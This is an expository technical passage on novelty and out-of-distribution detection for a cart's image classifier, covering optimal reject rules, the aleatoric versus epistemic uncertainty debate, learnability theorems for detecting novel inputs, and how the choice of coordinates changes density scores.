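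*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, for every rejection cost, thresholding a ratio of densities can give the same decisions as Chow's optimal rule. This ratio is a decreasing function of the expected loss, so computing it requires knowledge of the labels as well as the inputs.

### Combining expected error with novelty

A cart that meets both noisy images and new ones needs a rule that covers both. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out the best one. The abbreviation stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. In their set-up, familiar inputs have density p_in and novel ones have density p_out, and novel inputs have no correct label among the classifier's outputs. The monitor must accept at least a share t of the familiar inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise (1 − α) times the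 error rate among accepted familiar inputs plus α times the share of novel inputs that it accepts, where α is a weight that the user picks. The optimal monitor rejects inputs for which the following sum is too high:

η(x) + (α t / (1 − α)) × g(x), with g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Here η(x) is the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs. The proof resembles a knapsack problem, in which each accepted input adds to the total loss and helps fill the quota t. Accepting inputs in increasing order of loss per unit of quota fills the quota with the least total loss, and this ratio gives the formula. With α = ½ and t = 0.9, the sum is η(x) + 0.9 g(x). An image that is certainly familiar but has a 45% error rate then ranks equally with one that the classifier would certainly get right if it were familiar, but that is half as dense among novel images as among familiar ones.

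Without novel inputs, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. A monitor that uses only g(x) is optimal only if α is 1, meaning errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty. The formula also penalizes every novel input that the monitor accepts. This makes sense when the right answer is not among the network's possible outputs, but not for snowy inputs that the network predicts correctly.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa tested the formula on an ImageNet classifier. They estimated η(x) as one minus the probability of the top class, and trained a second model on novel images to estimate g(x). Each figure below is the combined cost averaged over all values of t, with α = ½, so lower is better.

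| Score | New classes close to the old | Plants | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability alone | 17.47 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
| g(x) alone | 14.14 | 11.22 | 11.75 |
| Both, by the formula | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.48 |
| Both, with g(x) from an unlabelled mixture | 6.37 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

Using both quantities cut the cost by roughly half or more. In the second and third rows, though, the model for g(x) was trained on images from the same novel collection it was later tested on, which the paper calls impossible in practice. The last row is more realistic because the model learned from a mixture of familiar and novel images that weren't marked as either, which engineers could collect by recording the camera's input during service. Existing novelty scores worked much less well in place of g(x). On new classes similar to the old ones, the best of these scores lowered the cost only from 17.47 to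 about 17.

*SCOD* also proves that no algorithm can learn this monitor from in-distribution data alone, even with labels, if it has to work for every pair of distributions. The appendix derives this from an impossibility theorem about novelty detection by Fang and colleagues, but a small example shows it directly. Suppose that familiar images fall half in region A and half in region B, that the network makes no errors on them, and that the monitor must accept at least half of them. If all novel images fall in A, the best monitor accepts only B, and if they all fall in B, the best monitor accepts only A. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner has to use the same monitor for both. If that monitor accepts a share *a* of region A and a share *b* of region B, then *a* + *b* is at least 1, so in one of the two cases it accepts at least half of the novel images. With α = ½,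 its loss in that case is at least 0.25 above the minimum, and more training data would not reduce this gap.

The result concerns only g(x), which the learner in the example lacks. Ordinary learning theory applies to η(x), which can be learned from labelled familiar data. Adding an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel inputs makes g(x) learnable too, as long as the novel distribution does not contain a share of the familiar one. The theorem would also not apply if novel inputs were assumed to fall only in certain regions.

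A pure density score can't capture the η(x) and g(x) in the formula, because the density of the training images provides neither the labels needed to estimate η(x) nor the knowledge of novel inputs needed to estimate g(x). The exception is g(x) when novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space of images, since g(x) is then proportional to 1/p_in(x).

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

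Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. People often expect a novelty score to track epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are usually measured with entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose a classifier must predict "left" or "right" in snow, and two rules are equally plausible. Under one rule the answer is "left" 90% of the time, and under the other it is "right" 90% of the time. Overall the two answers are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Somebody who knew the rule would still face 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 90–10 split, and this is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. They equal the mutual information between the rule and the answer, which is how much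 learning one would reveal about the other.

Squared error splits in a similar way. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) averages the error over all functions that remain plausible after training. This average is the sum of three terms: the expected noise variance, the variance of the plausible functions at x, and the squared gap between the network's output and the mean of those functions. Scarce data raise the variance of the plausible functions. The squared gap comes from the network's faults, such as being too small for the task. These faults can occur even where data are dense and noise is low, so they are another source of error on familiar inputs.

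A monitor can decide whether to reject a prediction from its total uncertainty alone, because Chow's rule compares the whole expected loss with the loss from stopping. Engineers need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when they choose what to do next. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect data, whereas for aleatoric uncertainty they might add a sensor or accept the stops.

Several recent papers dispute how well the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty holds up, partly because it depends on the model. A coin toss is the classic example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct only within a given model.

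Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, found a contradiction in the standard usage. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, but measure it by mutual information. Suppose the two rules for snow are exact, so that the answer is always "left" or always "right", and all training images show summer. The mutual information is 1 bit. More summer images would not reduce it, but one labelled image of snow would remove it. The measure therefore counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, although the definition excludes it. Young distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from the kind that requires data from elsewhere. If one training image in a thousand shows snow, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.61 bits after 500 images and below 0.01 bits after 5,000.

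Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited in-distribution data a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though novel inputs still exist. In their experiment with three ImageNet classes, novelty detection got worse as the training set grew. Their result is compatible with Young's example, though the two seem opposed, because each assumes a different set of candidate models. Li and colleagues fitted one linear layer, and enough data from any region determines its few parameters, which apply to the whole input space. In Young's example, the candidates agree on summer and differ only in snow, so summer data cannot distinguish between them.

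Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young trained sets of eight small networks on the version with the 90–10 rules, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, because every network had learned the same best answer, 50–50. This collapse applies to networks trained on many simulated tasks. For linear models trained on a single data set, Young proved that the disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights, which is unrelated to the problem. A monitor that used plain confidence would still have rejected the snow images, since all eight networks were 50% confident.

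Researchers also dispute whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be told apart in practice. Wizgall and colleagues generated target values for the inputs of 13 real data sets, so they knew the true uncertainties. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. In one method, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 1.00 with each other. Some overlap is real, since the true noise variance and the true variance of the plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42. This may be because the variance from uncertain weights is proportional to the noise, as in Williams and colleagues' formula. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), the epistemic estimate may shrink towards zero in very large networks,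 leaving a total that mostly follows the aleatoric estimate.

Others think that better training can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters, and trains the epistemic one on prediction error and the aleatoric one on persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a related study, found that the aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between people only in data sets that recorded such disagreement, which fits the argument that noise is visible only through labels. The aleatoric estimate was also nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, so it would have been a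 poor way to detect errors on those data sets.

Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty need not be a good novelty score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplham, Franc and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best strategy for detecting novel inputs generally differs from the scores used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on chemical measurements of white wines, then used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Red wines lie far from white ones, and distance from the training data alone had an AUROC of 0.98. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.54. The two methods that had tracked true epistemic uncertainty best scored about the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. A classifier trained on examples of both colours still reached 0.95.

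## When an input from a new distribution can be recognised at all

A better score would have helped with the wines, since a classifier trained on both colours could tell them apart. But every score fails on some new distributions, and under some conditions no algorithm can learn to recognise novel inputs, however much training data it gets.

### Every score has a blind spot

Suppose the cart works only in the loading bay for a month. In the earlier example, bay images made up half of the training data and had both a higher density and a higher error rate than yard images. A density-based novelty score ranks every new image below all the yard images from training, and above a training image from the bay only half the time. The AUROC for detecting the new distribution is therefore 0.25. The cart's error rate rises from 10% to 18%, but a monitor that used to reject the most novel tenth of images,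 all from the yard, now rejects none.

Any score that varies at all can also give an AUROC below ½ for some new distribution. Let q(x) again be the share of familiar inputs that score lower than x, with ties counted as half. The AUROC for detecting a new distribution is the average of q over that distribution. The average of q over P_X is ½, so if the score varies, q is below ½ for some inputs, and a new distribution concentrated on those inputs gives an AUROC below ½. If the score has no ties and the new distribution is the lowest-scoring tenth of P_X, the AUROC is 0.05.

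*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) also proves that any score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of P_X, can perform exactly at chance if different inputs can share the same score over a range of scores that has positive probability. There is then a distribution Q_X, different from P_X, from which a monitor rejects the same share of inputs as from P_X at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

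The proof keeps the distribution of scores fixed and changes which inputs produce them. For example, suppose two numbers describe each image and P_X is a circular Gaussian, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. If Q_X is P_X restricted to the right-hand half of the plane, distances from the centre have the same distribution as before, and so do the density values. Collecting more density values would therefore not reveal the change, although a plot of the points would.

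The theorem's condition about shared scores fails if each input is a single number and its score is that number. Every change in the input distribution then changes the distribution of scores, so the theorem does not apply, although the loading-bay argument still does.

### When density models prefer the wrong images

Density scores have also failed in this way on ordinary image collections. Deep generative models are neural networks that learn a distribution of images, and some can compute a density for any image. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Flagging low-density images as novel did worse than chance.

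One explanation is that these novel images have a high density under the training distribution. In a Gaussian distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 32 units away. An image at the centre would have the highest density but would almost never occur. Several researchers therefore proposed rejecting inputs outside the "typical set", roughly the region where samples fall.

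Zhang and colleagues think that errors in the learned densities are a more plausible explanation. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even after infinitely many draws, so its true density there should be zero. If the supports don't overlap, the true density separates familiar from novel inputs perfectly. This is a good argument about those pairs of collections, but it doesn't help engineers much, because they have only the learned density. (The true density also depends on the coordinates used to describe an image, as Le Lan and Dinh showed.)

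When the supports overlap, no score can be perfect, and the true density may not be the best score. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and novel inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 3. The true density of familiar inputs is ½ from 0 to 2 and zero elsewhere. It ranks half of the novel inputs correctly and ties on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.75. A wrong model that assigns a density of 0.6 between 0 and 1 and 0.4 between 1 and 2 has an AUROC of 0.875, the highest possible. It does better because its mistake happens to lower the density where novel inputs occur. If the novel inputs were uniform between −1 and 1 instead, the same mistake would lower the AUROC to 0.625.

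### What learning to detect novelty would mean

Although a single score can fail, an algorithm might still be able to use the training data to choose the right score for each problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of whether this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends it to the AUROC.

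In this set-up, an algorithm receives n labelled examples from the training distribution and no novel ones. It must output a rule that assigns each input either to one of the known classes or to an extra class, "novel". The theory concerns semantic shift, in which novel inputs belong to none of the known classes, so assigning one to a known class is always an error.

Let R_in be a rule's average loss on familiar inputs and R_out its average loss on novel ones. With one unit of loss per mistake, R_out is the share of novel inputs that the rule accepts. If a share π of inputs is novel, the overall risk is

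R = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out

Novelty detection is learnable only if the gap between the algorithm's expected risk and the lowest risk in the hypothesis class shrinks to zero at a single rate ε(n) for every allowed pair of familiar and novel distributions. Engineers rarely know how common novel inputs will be, so the same rate must also hold for every proportion π of novel inputs from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

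For the AUROC, the algorithm outputs a ranking instead, and its expected AUROC must approach the highest in the class. The AUROC does not depend on the share π, because it is computed from pairs of one familiar and one novel input.

Fang and colleagues found a simple test that every learnable problem must pass, the linear condition. It requires, for each allowed pair of distributions and each π,

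lowest R = (1 − π) × lowest R_in + π × lowest R_out

where each minimum is over the whole hypothesis class. In other words, avoiding errors on novel inputs must not conflict with avoiding them on familiar inputs.

A plot of risk against π shows why this is necessary. The training examples contain no information about π, so the algorithm's output can't depend on it, and its expected risk is a straight line. The lowest achievable risk is the lower edge of many straight lines, one for each rule. This edge is either straight or bulges upwards in the middle. If it bulges, a straight line close to it at both ends would pass below it in between, which is impossible because no algorithm can have a risk below the minimum.

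Fang and colleagues illustrated the effect of overlap between the familiar and novel distributions using the energy score, trained on up to 25,000 examples. When the distributions overlapped, the lowest achievable risk followed a bent line, which the method could not match because its own risk followed a straight line. Both lines were straight when there was no overlap.

### Overlapping distributions

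The linear condition fails for the two intervals. A rule that accepts everything from 0 to 2 makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that rejects everything from 1 to 3 makes none on novel inputs. Each separate risk can therefore be zero, so the linear condition requires that the combined risk can be zero too. It can't be, because half of each distribution lies between 1 and 2, where a rule has to treat familiar and novel inputs alike.

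| Novel share π | Risk if the rule accepts the overlap | Risk if it rejects the overlap | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An algorithm could match the best rule if π were always 50%, even though that rule has a risk of 0.25. But the best rule depends on π, which can't be determined from the training data. Suppose the algorithm's rule accepts a share *a* of the overlap. Its risk exceeds the minimum by (1 − *a*)/2 when novel inputs are very rare and by *a*/2 when nearly all inputs are novel. At least one of these is 0.25 or more, no matter how large n is.

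Knowing π would remove this conflict but would not show where novel inputs fall, which was the difficulty in the earlier example with regions A and B.

Fang and colleagues proved that when every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any hypothesis class containing two rules that disagree about which inputs are novel. The AUROC version of this result applies to any class containing two rankings that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

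The example with regions A and B also illustrates the AUROC result if each region is a single image. Half of the familiar inputs are then image A and half are image B, and all novel inputs are copies of one of the two. Ranking A as more novel gives an AUROC of 0.75 if the novel inputs are copies of A, and 0.25 if they are copies of B. Giving both images the same score gives 0.5 in either case. The best possible AUROC is 0.75 in both cases, so every algorithm falls at least 0.25 short in one of them.

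When the supports of the familiar and novel distributions overlap, combining the best novelty detector with the best classifier also doesn't always produce the best system. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give an example in which 40% of inputs are novel, the rest are split equally between two classes, and all three groups have the same distribution of images. The best detector accepts every input as familiar, since most are. The classifier then has to guess between the two classes, so the system is wrong 70% of the time. Calling every input novel would be wrong only 60% of the time. If the supports are disjoint, the detector and classifier can be learned separately.

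### Disjoint distributions and simple rules

One remedy is to assume that familiar and novel inputs never coincide, which seems reasonable for clothing and handwritten digits. Some rule must then separate the two perfectly, but the hypothesis class may not contain it.

Suppose half of the cart's training images come from night and half from midday, the novel images come from dusk, and a monitor can only use rules of the form "accept if brightness is at most c". Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar images. Accepting only night images makes no errors on novel images, but it rejects every midday image. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, the lowest risk of any such rule is 0.25, even though one rule has zero risk on familiar images and another has zero risk on novel images. The linear condition fails again, this time because the rules are too simple.

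Fang and colleagues proved that this problem is general. No single algorithm can learn detection for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, contains for each input at least one rule that rejects it, and has no upper limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. In ordinary yes-or-no classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension makes a class learnable. A simple class may still have a high error rate, but the training data show which of its rules is best. In detection, the training data show only how the rules treat familiar inputs, and comparing the rules also requires knowing how they treat inputs from the new distribution.

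The AUROC version gives an explicit limit on the number of possible inputs. Suppose that for each input the class contains a ranking that puts that input last, and let d be the VC dimension of the comparisons that the rankings make. Then detection is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7). With d = 10 and natural logarithms, the limit is about 1,500 inputs, which even a black-and-white picture of 11 pixels exceeds, with 2,048 possible versions.

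### Finite input spaces

Detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, the supports are disjoint and the class of detection rules is rich enough. Fang and colleagues studied the case where the known inputs all belong to one class, assuming that the available rules include one that accepts everything and that each input is rejected by at least one rule. They showed that detection is then learnable if and only if every possible rule is available, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. For the AUROC, the available ranking functions must include a perfect ranking for every allowed pair of distributions.

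An algorithm with such a class can memorise the training inputs, accepting those and rejecting all others. It never accepts a novel input, because the supports are disjoint, and it wrongly rejects a smaller share of familiar inputs as more of them appear in training.

Fang and colleagues also proved that for fully connected neural networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable for some architecture if and only if the input space is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even an 8-by-8 picture in pure black and white has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, about 18 billion billion. If all of them were familiar images and equally common, a camera taking 30 random pictures a second would need about 90 billion years to record 99% of them. A useful monitor has to accept images that were not in its training data, which requires an assumption about how images relate to each other.

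### A known list of training distributions

Another positive result assumes a finite list of possible training distributions instead of a finite input space. Each training distribution can be paired with infinitely many novel ones, but the class must satisfy what Fang and colleagues call the compatibility condition. For each training distribution on the list and any positive tolerance, the class must contain a rule whose R_in and R_out are both within that tolerance of their lowest values. The same rule must work for every novel distribution paired with that training distribution.

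The overlapping intervals violate this condition, because a rule must accept the overlap to have low risk on familiar inputs but reject it to have low risk on novel ones. If novel inputs always fell outside the interval from 0 to 2, a rule that accepts exactly that interval would satisfy the condition. The algorithm would not need information about where outside the interval they fall.

For a bounded input space and a finite list of distributions, detection is learnable if and only if the condition holds. The condition is sufficient because, with enough data, an algorithm can tell which distribution on the list it is dealing with and use the corresponding rule. The excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

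Fang and colleagues suggest that this fits practice, since researchers have only finitely many data sets. But infinitely many distributions could have produced the same finite set of recordings. The engineers have one set of yard images, and the distribution behind it could differ in endlessly many ways from every distribution they listed beforehand.

They also give a result that does not need such a list. It holds when some rule in the class makes no errors, the class is not too rich, and an equal mixture of familiar and novel inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout a region of finite size. The lower limit on density matters most because it ensures that no part of the region is empty, so a sizeable area without training examples must contain novel inputs. An algorithm can then choose the rule that accepts all the training examples and as little else as possible.

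### A gap too small to notice

Garov and Chaudhuri asked how much of this pessimism came from the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require a single rate ε(n) for all allowed distributions, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Under their weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must always stop and must reach any requested accuracy with any requested probability, but the amount of data it needs can depend on the distributions and need not be known in advance. They also let the algorithm output any rule, so a limited hypothesis class cannot cause failure.

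Disjoint supports are still not enough to guarantee reliable recognition of novel inputs. For every algorithm there is an allowed pair of distributions on which its expected risk is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that are novel. Accepting every input has a risk of π, so no algorithm can guarantee an improvement of more than π². If one image in a hundred is novel, the guaranteed risk can fall from 0.01 to 0.0099 at best.

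The proof starts with familiar inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Now cut out a tiny gap around some point y, and let all novel inputs equal y. If the gap is small enough, a training set of any given size will almost certainly look the same with or without it. Let λ be the highest expected risk that the algorithm has on any allowed pair. It can accept y with a probability of at most about λ/π, since otherwise its risk would exceed λ when the gap is there. This applies to every y between 0 and 1. When there is no gap, the algorithm therefore rejects at least a share 1 − λ/π of familiar inputs, so

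λ ≥ (1 − π)(1 − λ/π)

which rearranges to λ ≥ π(1 − π).

Garov and Chaudhuri also use this argument to disprove a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues, that the compatibility condition is enough to make novelty detection learnable whenever the hypothesis class is learnable in the ordinary sense. Their counterexample is the class of rules that accept every point between 0 and 1 except one. This class has VC dimension 1, so it is learnable in the ordinary sense.

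Their version of the conjecture differs from the original because it lets the rule depend on the novel distribution. In the original, one rule must work wherever in the gap the novel point lies, which a rule that rejects a single point can't do. The original conjecture is also false. A counterexample is the slightly richer class of rules that accept everything outside some open interval, which has VC dimension 2. One of these rules rejects exactly the gap, so the compatibility condition holds, but an algorithm can't find a gap that its data don't reveal. The theorem for finite lists still holds because a finite list can't contain gaps of every size in every place.

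### Why more data may not settle unseen inputs

In ordinary learning theory, the "no free lunch" theorem is roughly that nothing can be learned about unseen examples if every labelling of them is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri proved a version for novelty detection. They consider sets of inputs for which every division into familiar and novel occurs under some allowed pair of distributions. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, and probability can be moved freely within the distributions' supports, uniform learning is impossible.

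Take 3,000 images and choose 2,000 at random to be familiar, leaving 1,000 novel, with the images in each group equally common. An algorithm trains on 1,000 familiar images. Even if these are all different, 2,000 images remain unseen, half familiar and half novel, and the algorithm can't tell which are which. If a test image is novel with probability π, accepting every unseen image gives a risk of π, and rejecting them all gives (1 − π)/2. With π = 50%, the risk can't be below 0.25. Collecting 10,000 training images doesn't help, because the same construction works with 30,000 images.

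Ruling out such large sets would make ordinary classification learnable, but it does not make detection learnable. In the example with the gap, the novel distribution is always a single point, so no two inputs can both be novel, but detection still fails.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results build on a very conservative algorithm, which rejects any input that could be novel under at least one allowed pair of distributions that could have produced the training data. If the assumptions are true, it never accepts a novel input. The open question is how many familiar inputs it rejects.

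If disjoint supports are the only assumption, the algorithm accepts the training images themselves and nothing else, because any other image might be novel. Stronger assumptions let it accept more:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar support |
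| Disjoint supports, and a Hölder density for familiar or novel inputs | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar support |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex familiar support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex familiar support with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a size limit |

**Supports a fixed distance apart.** If every novel image is more than τ away from every familiar one, an algorithm can safely accept everything within τ of a training image. This is a nearest-neighbour distance score with τ as its threshold. To bound the number of training images, divide the region that may contain familiar images into M small cubes whose diagonal is τ. One training image in a cube is enough to make the algorithm accept the whole cube. With

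n = (M/ε) ln(M/δ)

training images, the algorithm has, with probability at least 1 − δ, found every cube that holds more than a share ε/M of the familiar images. The cubes it missed then hold at most a share ε in total.

If the familiar support has a diameter of at most 10τ, M is about 800 in two dimensions, and about 900,000 training images are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that the algorithm rejects at most 1% of familiar images. In ten dimensions, M is about 10¹⁸. The number of training images needed may be far smaller in practice, because cubes without familiar images don't count and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Without a limit on the size of the support, there is no uniform guarantee, because points spaced 2τ apart along a line can be familiar or novel in any combination.

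A Hölder density changes by at most C·r^γ between two points a distance r apart, for some fixed C and γ. With γ = 1, this is a Lipschitz condition with constant C. If the density of novel inputs is Hölder and is zero at each familiar input, it must stay low nearby. On a line with C = 1 and γ = 1, for example, at most 1% of novel inputs can lie within 0.1 of any given familiar input. An algorithm can therefore accept small neighbourhoods of the training examples at little risk.

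If the familiar density is the smooth one, it must fall gradually to zero before the novel region begins. The algorithm then estimates the density and accepts only inputs where the estimate is high enough, which rejects few familiar inputs. This is a rare theoretical justification for a density threshold, and it depends on the supports being disjoint. The uniform distribution between 0 and 2 doesn't meet the smoothness condition, because its density drops abruptly from ½ to zero.

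**Convex support.** Suppose the set of possible familiar inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. An algorithm can then accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. This works well on a line, where the hull is the interval from the lowest example to the highest, but it can fail badly in a plane. If 99% of familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite training set contains almost none of that edge, so the algorithm rejects about 99% of familiar inputs.

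Requiring a density rules out distributions that put all their probability on the edge of a disc, because the edge has zero area. But some densities put nearly all their probability in a very thin ring near the edge, so no single sample size works for all densities. Convexity is also hard to believe for raw images. It would require the set of possible images to include the average of a picture with a line on the left and one with a line on the right, which is a picture with two faint lines.

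### How pessimistic to be

Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detecting novelty may be more feasible than earlier theory suggested, and that practical methods may work because real data have helpful properties. They are right that requiring one rate for all distributions is very demanding. Their weaker guarantee can also be more useful than it sounds. If the supports are more than τ apart, the cautious algorithm never accepts a novel image, and the engineers can measure its false alarms on new images from the familiar distribution. They can keep recording until the false-alarm rate falls below 1%, though they can't know in advance how long that will take.

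But the training data contain no novel images, so the engineers can't use them to confirm that the supports are τ apart. Suppose they set τ at 2 when some novel images lie only 1 away from familiar ones. The monitor will accept those novel images, and its false-alarm rate will look better than with the correct τ, because a larger τ makes it accept more images of both kinds. Hölder constants have the same weakness. The difficulty now lies in an assumption about inputs that nobody has yet recorded, rather than in the algorithm.

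Garov and Chaudhuri's work makes the outlook worse in one respect, since they proved that disjoint supports are insufficient even with unlimited rules and the weaker definition. They acknowledge that their results don't explain why detectors succeed across varied benchmarks. They suspect that the worst case is the wrong standard, because no adversary picks the test distribution after seeing the algorithm. Averaging over plausible distributions might give better results, but someone would have to specify which distributions are plausible.

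The benchmark results at least agree with the theory about which cases are easy. Novelty scores helped Li and colleagues' classifiers most when the novel images were very different from the familiar ones, which is when the assumption of well-separated supports is most plausible. Fang and colleagues call the case of similar images an open question, which the Hölder results partly answer.

More information at run time would also help. Fang and colleagues note that PQ learning, a separate line of theory, gives guarantees when the algorithm can use unlabelled test inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest judging a whole batch of inputs at once. For the cart confined to the loading bay, no single image is evidence of a change, but 30 bay images in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion if images were drawn independently from the training distribution. Consecutive camera frames are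 far from independent, so the engineers would have to use images taken far enough apart for the cart to have had time to move between bay and yard.

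## How the choice of representation decides what counts as novel

In theory, novelty is detectable when familiar and novel inputs lie a known distance apart, or when one of their densities changes gradually. But distance and density both depend on how a scene is represented as numbers, so the choice of representation can change which inputs look novel. For example, one camera may record light intensities and another their square roots, while many monitors use a network's internal features instead of pixels.

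### Density in different coordinates

Suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each input, and familiar inputs have density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so a density score ranks the second input as more novel. Recording x² instead loses no information, because x can be recovered from it. A short interval of width dx around x holds a probability of 2x dx, and its width in the new coordinate is also 2x dx, so the density is 1 everywhere and the two inputs rank as equally novel. In the coordinate x⁴, the same interval has width 4x³ dx, so the density is 1/(2x²) and the first input ranks as more novel.

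| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Inputs rejected by a monitor that rejects the least dense 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | No basis for choosing |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x above 0.97 |

If a change of coordinates f stretches the space around x by some factor, it divides the density at x by that factor. Le Lan and Dinh base their case against density scores on this formula. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object counts as an anomaly should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions is used. Even a perfect density model fails this requirement, because its scores change with the coordinates. A perfect classifier meets it, because its rule can be translated into any coordinates.

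They also proved that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Let p be the density of familiar inputs, positive everywhere, and let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Replace x with

z(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

If the new coordinate stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), the density there becomes p(x) divided by that factor, which is s(x). When several numbers describe an input, changing one of them is enough. Setting s to 1 everywhere makes the density uniform. For example, if the original density is 2x, the new coordinate is x². Rejecting inputs outside the typical set doesn't help, since every input is typical of a uniform distribution.

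Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help either. Some systems learn coordinates in which familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In two dimensions, the centre of that distribution is 90 times as dense as a point three standard deviations away. Le Lan and Dinh show that a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can swap the densities of these two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The change first maps the distribution to a uniform one. It then rotates the area around the midpoint of the two points, by half a turn at their distance from the midpoint and by a smaller angle further out, falling to zero. This rotation preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first map restores the Gaussian.

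Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely choose coordinates to mislead a density score, but cameras process light in ways their users may not fully understand. Suppose one camera records light intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, and another records its square root. Switching from the first to the second multiplies an image's density by 2√I for each pixel of intensity I. This factor is 0.4 per pixel for a dark picture with I = 0.04 throughout, and 1.6 for a bright one with I = 0.64. With only 1,000 pixels, the switch raises the bright picture's density relative to the dark one's by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². A perfect density model might therefore classify the cart's pictures of the yard at dusk as familiar with one camera and novel with the other.

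A region with zero probability has zero probability in every coordinate system, so Zhang and colleagues' argument about disjoint supports holds in all of them. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the supports overlap. Renaming discrete inputs, such as digital images, also leaves their probabilities unchanged. But someone must still decide which inputs to count as the same, and that choice changes the probabilities.

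### What a density score assumes about novel inputs

A ratio of two densities does not depend on coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. This applies to g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x), the novelty term in Franc and colleagues' rule for rejecting inputs. For example, if novel inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and familiar ones have density 2x, then g(x) = 1/(2x). Using x⁴ as the coordinate changes the two densities to 1/(4x³) and 1/(2x²), but their ratio is still 1/(2x).

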